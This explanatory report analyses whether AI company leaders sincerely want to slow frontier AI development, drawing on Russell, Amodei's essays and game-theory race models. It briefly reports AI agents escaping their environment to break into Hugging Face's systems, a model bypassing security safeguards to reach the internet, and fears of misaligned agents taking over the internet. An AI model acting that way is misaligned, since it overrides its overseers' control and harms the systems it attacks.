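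Russell was therefore wrong to tell NDTV that only Amodei had spoken publicly. Hassabis had done so a month earlier, and had gone further by accepting the idea of a pause. The AFP version, in which "some" had spoken, is accurate about the number of people but less accurate about what they wanted. Neither man had said in Davos that he wished he could stop, and the pause Hassabis would accept depended on every country in the world.

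Musk has the most contradictory record. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking companies to pause the training of the most powerful models for six months, and later that year he launched xAI to build such models. He has recommended Russell's book *Human Compatible* on his social network, X. "He's in the race," Russell told Whitworth, but he didn't know how Musk had ended up there. In a summer 2026 interview with The Economist, Musk suggested that the heads of the main companies should meet to discuss safety, and that each company should let its competitors examine a new model for a week or two. He thought competitors would find problems that a government official without deep technical knowledge would miss, according to *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026).

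### Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay

Employees were pushing for a slowdown before most of their bosses said much about it. In February, Forster reported for AFP that staff had resigned publicly from OpenAI and Anthropic and spoken of their ethical concerns. By 28 July, 1,134 employees of frontier companies had signed a public statement called "Pacing the Frontier", 267 of them anonymously, according to akrolsmir's copy of the list (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). In August, AI agents run by OpenAI escaped their intended environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused part of its development work.

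Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes the week after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on Thursday 3 September. That Sunday, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend) and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Two days later, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, writing that it and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

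Coxon had spent three years at Anthropic, and 100 million people saw his posts, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). He had previously worked at OpenAI, the other company he accused. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, wrote that "Jacob is correct here". Hubinger believed the company was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one.

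Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) on Saturday 12 September. Its central demand is that "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because it was helping to build its successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The other was that the Hugging Face attack had shown him what a group of misaligned agents would try to do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet.

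He also explained that he had not wanted a pause in 2023 because he did not see what anyone would do with the extra time. Models were then too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so studying their alignment would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models have the faults that researchers need to study, and he thought that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk. This is a reasonable account of what researchers could have learned in 2023, but it leaves out what governments could have done with the time, since legislatures can write laws before dangerous models exist.

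The plan has three steps:

- Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
- Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress", with government support where the law would otherwise get in the way.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

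Russell had told AFP that no company head could disarm "unilaterally". Amodei used the same word in September ("Anthropic is unilaterally committing to this step now"), but the step was letting in outside evaluators. Slowing down came under the other two steps, which depend on other companies and on governments, and he added that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Letting evaluators in went further than the private regret Russell had described, but Amodei's position on speed had not changed since Davos.

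### How the others replied

According to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Amodei's essay appeared at 10 a.m. in New York, and an hour later Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Berkowitz found this surprising and said Musk had stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown, but this overlooks the letter Musk signed in 2023. Altman responded at 12.30 p.m., and at 7 p.m. Hassabis wrote that the direction was correct although "the details need working through".

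Reece's *Pacing the frontier* (2026) reports that Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and wrote that OpenAI had been discussing this for weeks. He promised to admit evaluators on the same terms as Anthropic. Huamani quotes him as saying that progress would continue to be rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be". He accepted that safety measures would be costly but thought them worth it. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports him saying that OpenAI need not wait for legislation, or for an exemption from competition law, before dealing with safety, which is a significant concession because it removes an excuse for delay.

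Zuckerberg disagreed with all of them. He wrote that every company had the "responsibility and incentive" to go no faster than safe training allowed, and that it could do this on its own. He thought the threat of legal liability gave companies a strong motive to be careful. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips the others use to train their models, said market forces were enough and no new laws were necessary. Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed "deliberate pacing" but objected to leaving it to "a handful of entities".

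After that weekend, four of the five men had said publicly that AI development should slow down, though none of the five had asked to stop. That is much more support than Russell could have cited in February. Zuckerberg is a clear exception to "each of the CEOs". He may say something else in private, but Russell has not identified him as doing so.

### What the companies did

OpenAI's actions partly matched Altman's words. In September it delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and reached the internet without permission, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Altman also put off OpenAI's stock market listing until after 2026, saying the company had too much safety work to do and could do it better while private.

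Anthropic went ahead with its own IPO on 19 November and raised $81 billion, the largest sum on record. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released new models that month, as Zvi noted.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would start pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model in January instead of November. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), he said that no incident had prompted the delay, that it had helped staff find and fix more than 18,000 security issues, and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied by January. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) adds that more than 100 employees were moving to safety work. Amodei called the six-week delay substantial, since American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

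The six-week delay is a substantial sacrifice, but it slows progress only a little. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) cites an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if the company made no progress during the six weeks, a year at the doubled speed would still bring about 1.8 times as much progress (2 × 46 ÷ 52) as a full year at the old speed.

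Amodei also promised that after training any model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic would wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. The Straits Times notes that he recommends 60 to 90 days. Acting alone, Anthropic will therefore wait about a sixth to a quarter as long as he thinks companies should. The difference roughly indicates how much of his preferred slowdown he believes one company can manage by itself, and it fits Russell's picture of people who would do more if their rivals had to do it too. Lotz reported that, on the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

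Lobbying and fundraising are harder to reconcile with a wish to stop. In January, Transformer reported that OpenAI was seeking more than $50 billion from investors, and that large technology and AI companies had spent $109 million on lobbying in 2025, including $26.3 million by Meta, $13.1 million by Google and $3 million by OpenAI. Companies lobby on many issues, and these totals don't show what they asked for. In September, Axios quoted Alex Bores, a New York legislator, as saying that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. A few days later, Altman offered evaluators access, but the offer was voluntary, so OpenAI could withdraw it in a way it could not withdraw from a legal requirement.

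Political donations are even more ambiguous evidence of what the heads of AI companies want. Musk reportedly gave $10 million to a Senate candidate who supports President Trump, whose administration has largely resisted binding rules on AI, but he may well have had reasons unrelated to AI.

### Fear, marketing or strategy?

The simplest explanation is that the company heads mean what they say. Amodei was working on the risks of AI in 2016, years before he had a company to promote. Some employees have also expressed fear against their own interests. Coxon left two months before his stock options would have vested, according to *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026). Hubinger and Pachocki kept their jobs, but they admitted things about their employers that a publicity department would not have chosen to share. The fear inside the companies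 is therefore probably real, but this is weaker evidence about the company heads, who have more to gain from continuing.

Sceptics think that talk of extinction is a form of advertising, because it implies that the product is very powerful. Quartz read Amodei's January essay as partly a "positioning statement". Karpf (2026) observed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down, and that it was preparing to sell shares while boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. The warnings did not visibly put off investors, and Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day Amodei announced the training delay.

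But a company that only wanted advertising would need only to talk. Advertising does not explain why a company would give outsiders access passes and laptops so that they could report its incidents, or why it would delay training its next product. It also does not explain what company heads told Russell in private, where no customers could hear them. The charge also has little bearing on whether the danger exists, since a company can make money from a true warning.

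David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump official, suspected "regulatory capture", in which companies shape regulation to suit themselves, often by hindering competitors. Some of the proposals would give the leading companies a lot of influence. Hassabis wants a standards body that would probably depend on industry money, and Musk would let companies inspect their rivals' models. Amodei wants governments to make other frontier companies match what Anthropic already does.

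Other details count against the suspicion. Amodei wants US states to remain free to pass stricter laws than any federal one, and he thinks companies that comply with the rules should still be liable for harm they cause carelessly. A company that wanted to use its own regulations to protect itself would be unlikely to ask for either. OpenAI's resistance to mandatory audits suggests that it saw them as a burden on itself rather than a way to hinder others. Sacks had dared both companies to slow down without waiting for the government, and by December each had slowed down slightly.

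Most of the record fits the explanation that company heads do fear AI, and believe the world is safer if their own company builds it. Amodei says almost exactly this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he argues that Anthropic lowers the overall risk by showing that responsible practices are possible, so that competitors copy them. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and says those companies then take much more interest in those practices. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and admits that it works better for the company in front, although "being ahead also accelerates the field".

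Someone who believes this can warn of catastrophe and still release a new model without hypocrisy. They would also welcome a general slowdown that left their company in the lead, but they would not want to stop. Amodei writes that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". "Infeasible" is close to what Russell reported, but "undesirable" contradicts it. Amodei's reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he thinks people can build it safely.

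In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic's example encourages competitors to copy its speed as well as its caution. He considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate for superintelligence, so he doesn't think spreading them justifies the added speed. He also notes that Amodei himself says a company can set a good example from second place, which weakens the case for trying to lead.

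Russell also assumes that everyone involved would regard a loss of human control as a disaster. Lotz cites a November report that some Anthropic employees now expect humanity to hand authority over to superintelligent systems safely rather than fight to keep it. Amodei rejected that idea and disputed the reporting. He has also said that Anthropic would stop if it believed that safe AI was impossible. Anthropic itself would make that judgment, and in September its head of alignment research wrote that the company did not yet have a plan for superintelligence.

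## Why no company stops on its own

Russell explains in two steps why frightened people keep building AI. A company that slows down falls behind its rivals, and its investors then replace the person in charge with somebody who will speed up again. Amodei also blames commercial incentives for what he calls "a race to the bottom". If both steps hold, the sincerity of the company heads makes little difference. But how well they hold depends on what the companies stand to lose, how close they are in the race, and who can fire whom.

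### Two companies

Suppose two companies must each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. If both pause, they share the market and each gets 50. If only one races, it wins the whole market, worth 100, but runs a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, and the company that paused gets nothing. If both race, each has an even chance of winning and so expects 50, but the risk of catastrophe rises to 20 per cent. A catastrophe wipes out any gain and leaves each company with a loss of L, whether or not it raced.

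A company that races alone therefore expects 0.85 × 100 − 0.15L, or 85 − 0.15L, while the company that paused expects −0.15L. If both race, each expects 0.8 × 50 − 0.2L, or 40 − 0.2L. The table shows one company's expected payoff for three values of L.

| What the companies do | L = 100 | L = 400 | L = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| It races, the other pauses | 70 | 25 | −65 |
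| It pauses, the other races | −15 | −60 | −150 |
| Both race | 20 | −40 | −160 |

If the other company pauses, racing is the better choice only when 85 − 0.15L is more than 50, so L must be below about 233. If the other company races, racing too is the better choice only when 40 − 0.2L is more than −0.15L, so L must be below 800.

When L is below 233, each company does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so a promise to pause does little unless somebody enforces it. With L at 100, a company gains 20 by breaking a joint pause, so it will comply only if the expected penalty is more than 20. If inspectors catch half of all cheats, the fine has to be more than 40.

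When L is between 233 and 800, each company prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only together, and who go after hares when they doubt one another. No fine is necessary, but each company needs good evidence that the other has paused. With L at 400, a company should pause if it thinks the other is more than 44 per cent likely to do so, but with L at 250 that threshold rises to 92 per cent.

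When L is above 800, each company's best choice is to pause, whatever the other does. If the companies race anyway, they must have underestimated the danger, and better information could be enough to stop them.

It is hard to say which case fits the real companies, partly because L differs between a company and the person who runs it. Shareholders cannot lose more than they invested, so for the company as a business L is probably no larger than the prize, which makes the race a prisoner's dilemma. The person in charge could also lose their family and everyone they know, and might put L in the thousands. That person could sincerely tell Russell "I wish I could stop" and still keep working on AI.

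The figure of 800 also depends on how much risk the second racer adds, which in the example is five percentage points. If it added only one, L would have to exceed 4,200 for pausing to be the better reply to a racing rival. If the second racer added none, the company would face the same chance of losing L whether it raced or paused, so it would always race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues for a similar conclusion about AGI. Standard theory recommends waiting when an investment is irreversible and could go badly wrong, but the paper argues that fear of coming second removes the value of waiting, so the players race however large the shared catastrophe is. This seems too strong for the one or two leading companies, since each probably adds a good deal of risk. It is more convincing for the fifth or sixth company in the race, which can tell itself that the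 danger will be much the same without it.

Some companies believe they make the race safer. Suppose a careful company thinks its rival would run a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe alone, but that the risk would fall to 12 per cent if the careful company raced too, because it might win. Racing is then better than pausing by 44 + 0.03L, so the reason to race grows with L, the severity of the catastrophe. More alarming information about AI would therefore not necessarily slow such a company down. This reasoning is close to Amodei's argument for Anthropic's existence. Several companies can each believe they are the careful one, but they cannot all be right.

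The companies in the example also choose only once. In practice they decide again with every model, so one of them could pause briefly, see whether the others follow, and resume if they don't. Repetition usually makes cooperation easier, because a company that cheats loses its partners' cooperation later. It helps much less if the winner of the next round could get too far ahead for anyone to ever catch up.

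### Racing to the Precipice

The best-known model of an AI race comes from *Racing to the Precipice*, which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman circulated in 2013 and published in 2016. Teams in the model choose how careful to be, not just whether to race or pause. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) sets out the basic version. Each team has a capability c, between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's s is the probability that it avoids disaster. Every team's payoff is 0 if there is a disaster.

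A team that wins safely gets a payoff of 1. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is "enmity", or how much the teams mind losing to each other. When e = 1, losing to a safe rival is as bad for a team as disaster.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the second team can win only by choosing a level just below s − Δ. It will do so if its payoff from winning, s − Δ, is greater than its payoff from losing, (1 − e)s, where e measures how much teams mind losing. This happens when s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader can't choose a higher safety level than Δ/e without being overtaken. With a lead of 0.2 and e = 1, the leader chooses 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If the teams minded losing half as much, the leader could choose 0.4. A leader whose advantage is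 larger than e can choose complete safety.

Extra teams make this worse because they tend to shrink the lead. The next table shows the chance of disaster when e = 1 and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With n teams, the average lead is 1/(n + 1), which is also the winner's average level of safety. If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, each team chooses a safety level of 1/n.

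| Number of teams | Nobody knows any capability | Everybody knows every capability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |
| 10 | 90% | 91% |

Armstrong and his co-authors found it surprising that information could increase the danger. A leader who knows that a rival is close behind has to cut safety to stay in front, whereas teams that don't know where they stand can be a little more careful. This result applies only to knowing who is ahead. Knowing how dangerous AI is, or whether a rival has really paused, can help in the two-company example. A government that wanted openness from AI companies would do well to ask for those two kinds of information before publishing a ranking of the companies.

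They also found that extra teams and enmity do the most harm when winning depends more on taking risks than on skill. When skill matters much more, the best team is often so far ahead that it doesn't need to cut corners.

Leads in the real race are small. Amodei says they are rarely more than a few months among American companies. There is some enmity too. In New Delhi, Tallinn mentioned a photograph from the previous day in which Altman and Amodei, on stage with the Indian prime minister, would not link hands. One proposal for reducing the stakes is the windfall clause named in the 2021 paper's title. Companies would promise in advance to give away much of any enormous profit. If such a promise cut e from 1 to 0.5, the risk with two fully informed teams would fall from 67 per cent to 42 per cent.

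The percentages follow from the assumptions and are not forecasts. The most questionable assumption is that safety work only slows a team down. Customers want systems that do what they ask, and Amodei says careful practices help Anthropic recruit. If he is right, some safety work helps a company compete. It is less clear that delaying a model that already works well enough to sell would do so.

### What a pause would cost

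A company that stops while its rivals continue loses more when progress is fast, and in 2026 progress was very fast. For the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), staff of the evaluation group METR spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the main result, that Anthropic's scores on an index combining many tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

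At that rate, a company that stops for six weeks gives up what would once have been more than eleven weeks of progress, or between 9 and 17 weeks across METR's interval. Anthropic's delay therefore looks more generous than its length suggests. Whether the company can recover depends on how fast its rivals are improving. If they are still improving at the old pace, Anthropic could make up a six-week pause in about seven weeks. If they have accelerated as much as Anthropic has, it would stay six weeks behind until they slowed down or made a mistake.

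METR examined only Anthropic in this way. When it included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the skills that matter for AI research are improving rapidly in models that are already public, and that these skills have become harder to measure. A company considering a pause could therefore not be sure how fast its competitors were moving, or how far behind a pause would leave it.

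There are other reasons to treat the figure of 1.9 with care. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and that many of the tests have clear right answers, unlike much real work. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster. The public therefore cannot check how fast AI is advancing, partly because the companies fear helping their competitors.

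METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI itself, which now does part of the research. By a crude subtraction, a company that kept AI out of its research would fall from 1.9 times the old pace to about 1.2 times. After a year, it would be more than eight months of old-pace progress behind a rival that kept using AI. Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days before using a new model for research slows research far less, since staff can keep using the previous model. Häggström (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that the offer is so inadequate that it almost leaves him speechless. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models would come between the start of full self-improvement and a critical level of capability, in which case the waits would add up to 12 weeks.

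A larger worry is that the acceleration could compound. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, calculates that if it does, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. She also thinks Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy, which is roughly a doubling of the earlier pace of progress that can plausibly be attributed to AI. Anthropic first told prospective investors that it might soon meet this threshold. On 10 November it told them that it had, based on what it expected from future models. If progress compounds, a lead of a few weeks could become impossible to close. That prospect gives each company more reason to fear pausing alone, although it also strengthens the world's reasons for wanting all of them to pause.

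OpenAI's pause in August is the nearest thing to a test of what happens when one company stops. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported the pause a little over two weeks before the company released GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Astra was so popular that OpenAI ran short of computing power and had to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. So the pause did not visibly drive customers away, but they were buying a model that was nearly ready when it began. The disadvantage of stopping training shows up only in later models. Altman evidently expected it to be considerable, because Siddiqui also reports that he talked to staff about persuading rival companies to join a voluntary pause.

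### Could investors replace the person in charge?

Russell's second step works only if investors can remove a company head and would want to. At two of the main companies, Meta and xAI, they cannot. Zuckerberg owns roughly an eighth of Meta but controls about 60 per cent of the votes, because most of his shares carry ten votes each. SpaceX owns xAI, and Musk has long held most of the votes at SpaceX. Either man could halt his company's AI work against his investors' wishes, though he might lose a lot of money.

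Hassabis is in a weaker position because Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, where he has a boss who could replace him. But Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold about half of its votes, so outside shareholders could not force that decision on them.

Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and can choose most of its directors. In principle, this protects a chief executive who slows down for safety. But Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. No serious dispute has become public, so nobody outside the company can say how the trustees would act in one.

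On 17 November 2023 the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The directors had the legal right to do this, and investors had no vote. But Microsoft, the largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and any employees who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to accept. Many had been about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

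The episode partly supports Russell, because people with money at stake overruled a board that was supposed to put humanity first. But Russell describes investors removing a company head, and here they rescued one. The directors had not publicly accused Altman of going too fast. The investors also could not have won without the employees, who threatened to leave and would have left the board running an empty company. A head who slowed down with the staff's support, which Altman might have had in September 2026, would be much harder to remove.

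Tallinn, an early investor, told the New Delhi panel that investors no longer play much of a role. He said they could have influenced the companies five or ten years ago, but the leading companies were now too big and would soon sell shares to the public. After that, he said, "if somebody's not funding, somebody else will". According to Digital Watch, the moderator, former American diplomat Eileen Donahoe, had just said that investors were "obviously playing a decisive role in shaping the incentives".

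Tallinn and Donahoe were talking about different kinds of influence. Tallinn is right that no single investor can slow an AI company down by refusing to fund it. But a company that depends on thousands of investors has to keep most of them happy, and this is what Donahoe meant by incentives. Bove cites forecasts that American spending on AI infrastructure would exceed $600 billion in 2026. Most companies could not pay their share without outside money, so investors can punish a slow company without firing anyone, by preferring a faster one. Karpf describes the companies as racing for "market share" and "investor cash", and how much cash they attract depends heavily on their market share.

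Investors may not prefer the faster company. Anthropic's shares rose on the day it announced its training delay, opening about 7 per cent higher (Nolan, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, 2026). Amodei has also kept his job, although he writes that Anthropic has "at many points" given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission.

One day's trading is weak evidence, though. Nolan notes that rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had spread over the weekend, and some investors may have bought for that reason. Others may have thought that a safer model would sell better, or that a company able to afford a delay must be confident. Six weeks is also very short. Nobody knows what shareholders would do if a company stopped for a year while its competitors carried on, which is the case Russell has in mind.

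### The United States and China

The arms race Russell described to AFP is between companies. Many politicians and executives use the same phrase for the competition between the United States and China, which works differently. Investors cannot dismiss a government for slowing down, as they can a company's leaders. But two companies in the same country can ask its government to enforce an agreement between them, while two great powers have no higher authority to enforce theirs.

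Some researchers object to calling AI development an arms race. Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, argued in 2021 that military spending on AI was far too small to qualify, and that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity rather than a weapon. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge warned in 2018 that talk of a race could start one by persuading each country that the other had already begun. A country that builds more missiles than its rival also does not normally expect to lose control of them. If Russell is right about loss of control, the country that builds superintelligence first could be the first to be harmed by it.

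The phrase does fit in one respect, because each side speeds up out of fear of the other. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and Brockman published on 30 November, refers to countries' growing stake in having the most capable systems. Tallinn thought this left the United States "conflicted", since it relies on AI for its economic strength and so hesitates to interfere with the companies.

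*Against racing to AGI* (2025) examines the view that a government, most often the American one, should try to reach AGI before anyone else. On this view, the government should avoid rules that slow its own developers and try to slow down everyone else's. The paper argues that this policy has severe problems even for a country that cares only about its own interests. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) goes further, arguing that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

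The two-company example suggests how that could happen. For a government, losing control of the country is about as bad as any outcome, so its L is probably well above 233. Now suppose each government also dreads the other's victory, so losing the race counts as −100 for it instead of 0. If its rival races, it will then race too as long as L is below 1,700, rather than 800. But the threshold for racing against a rival that has paused stays at 233, because the dread adds no reason to race in that case. The dread makes cooperation in the stag hunt harder without turning it into a prisoner's dilemma. Each government would still rather pause than race if it could be sure the other would pause, so ways to verify a pause are more valuable than threats.

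Russell also rejects the idea that a reckless China would take advantage of any American caution. He says that China regulates AI more strictly than the United States does, and Bove likewise lists China among the powers that have taken a harder line. This is true of the products that companies offer to the public, which need official approval in China. But much of that regulation controls what chatbots say, and a government can censor chatbots while pushing its developers towards AGI. China's regulation is therefore good evidence that Beijing is willing to restrain its companies, but weaker evidence that it would restrain them in the way Russell wants.

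Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while continuing to restrict its access to advanced chips. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he welcomes a White House plan for a hotline on which the two countries would report AI incidents. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, the leader can maintain a safety level of Δ/e, where Δ is its lead and e is the enmity between competitors. Chip restrictions should increase the American lead and so allow more caution, but they may also increase enmity, which would offset some of that gain.

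The competitors Amodei describes as only a few months apart are American, so a US law could apply to them, although he blamed foreign adversaries at Davos. The United States could therefore slow most of the race Russell described to AFP without an agreement with Beijing, for as long as its companies stay ahead of China's.

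## How AI risk compares with the risk accepted from nuclear power

A government that wanted to slow the AI race by law would have to decide how much risk to accept. Russell argues that because people accept only a tiny yearly chance of a nuclear meltdown, they should accept a much smaller chance of human extinction, about one in 100 million per year. The people building AI put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent or more.

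### Russell's sum

Russell has given several figures for the gap between those numbers. In December 2025 he told Whitworth that AI systems were "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". At a conference in Munich in January, he said the world was off by a factor of 10 million, according to The New World's *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*. Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026) summarises an online IASEAI session later that month, in which he compared a 20 per cent chance of extinction with the same limit, which makes a factor of 20 million.

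He reportedly gave the largest figure, a factor of 10 to 50 million, at AI Safety Connect Day in February. Lokmat Times does not mention the remark in its report on the event, and the event page has no recording or transcript, so the exact wording is uncertain.

| Occasion | Acceptable chance of a meltdown, per year | Acceptable chance of extinction, per year | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview with Whitworth, December 2025 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion | 100,000 to 1 million |
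| Munich, January 2026 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 million | 10 million |
| IASEAI session, 29 January 2026 | Not reported | 1 in 100 million | 20 million (implied) |
| AI Safety Connect Day, 18 February 2026 | Not reported | Not reported | 10 to 50 million |

The Munich figure is 10 per cent divided by the limit of one in 100 million. The February range probably came from dividing estimates of 10 and 50 per cent by the same limit, which gives 10 million and 50 million, but this is a reconstruction.

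The December figure doesn't follow from the numbers printed beside it. If the limit is between one in 100 million and one in a billion, a 10 per cent chance is 10 million to 100 million times too high. Russell may have divided by the meltdown limit by mistake, which would give a million. Or he may have adjusted for time, because his limit is per year and the 10 per cent chance covers a whole period. Spread evenly over a century, 10 per cent is about 0.1 per cent a year, which is 100,000 to a million times his limits. If he made this adjustment, his lowest figure was also his most careful one, but nothing in the interview confirms that he did.

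The later versions exaggerate the gap by comparing a yearly limit with a chance over many years. A probability p spread evenly over n years is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>1/n</sup> per year. Over ten years, 10 per cent becomes 1.05 per cent a year and 50 per cent becomes 6.7 per cent, so the AI risk is about 1 million to 7 million times the limit. Over thirty years, it is 350,000 to 2.3 million times the limit.

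Spreading the risk evenly across years is misleading if the danger comes with the first superintelligent system. Most of the risk would then fall in a single year, and for that year the full factor of 10 million is about right. Even with the risk spread evenly, the companies would not meet a limit of one in 100 million per year. At that rate, a 10 per cent chance of extinction would take about ten million years to build up.

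### What regulators accept

Russell's two figures for a meltdown are 100 and 1,000 times stricter than the official American goal. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects designers to show that large core meltdowns would happen less than once in 10,000 years. Russell's less strict figure, one in a million, is closer to a guideline that the commission proposed in 1986 for a large release of radioactive material, which normally requires the containment to fail as well as the core. It is also close to what the designers of the newest reactors calculate for core damage.

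The actual rate of core damage has been higher than any of these numbers. In roughly 20,000 reactor-years of commercial operation, the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima destroyed or badly damaged five reactor cores, or about one for every 4,000 reactor-years.

If Russell had started from the American goal and still made the limit for extinction 10 to 100 times stricter than the limit for a meltdown, as he did with Whitworth, the limit for extinction would be between one in 100,000 and one in a million per year. A 10 per cent chance of extinction over ten years would exceed that limit by a factor of about 1,000 to 10,000, far less than 10 million.

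But extinction is far more than 100 times as bad as a meltdown. If a reactor accident eventually killed 4,000 people, and the limit fell in proportion to deaths, the limit for an event that killed 8.2 billion people would be one in 20 billion per year. Russell starts from too strict a figure for reactors and then tightens it too little for extinction. His limit of one in 100 million lies between the results of the two calculations.

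British nuclear rules allow a comparison that doesn't depend on how much worse extinction is than a nuclear accident. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that the British nuclear industry treats a risk of death as "unacceptable" above one in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. Between those levels, operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. These limits protect individuals, and each person's chance of dying in an extinction is the same as the chance of extinction. A 10 per cent chance over ten years is about 100 times the level Britain calls unacceptable, and no regulator would let a reactor run at that level of risk. This is probably the fairest short comparison, and it makes Russell's figure of millions look excessive.

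Reactor limits also apply to each plant separately. If each of the world's 440 or so reactors just met the American goal, one would melt down about every 23 years. A limit on extinction risk has to cover all AI companies together, because any of them could cause extinction. If five companies shared Russell's limit equally, each would be allowed a risk of one in 500 million.

In December 2025 testimony quoted by PC Gamer, Russell also said the risk from AI should be comparable to or better than "the background risk that we face from asteroids and so on". In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance that an asteroid or comet would end humanity's prospects at about one in a million per century, or one in 100 million per year. Russell's figure is therefore reasonable for asteroids.

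Russell's reason for picking asteroids is less clear. Ord put the total risk from all natural causes, mostly enormous volcanic eruptions, at about one in 10,000 per century. That is about one in a million per year, which is 100 times Russell's limit and equal to Britain's "broadly acceptable" level. Natural risks are also an odd guide to what people will accept, since nobody chose them and governments pay astronomers to look for asteroids in the hope of reducing the danger.

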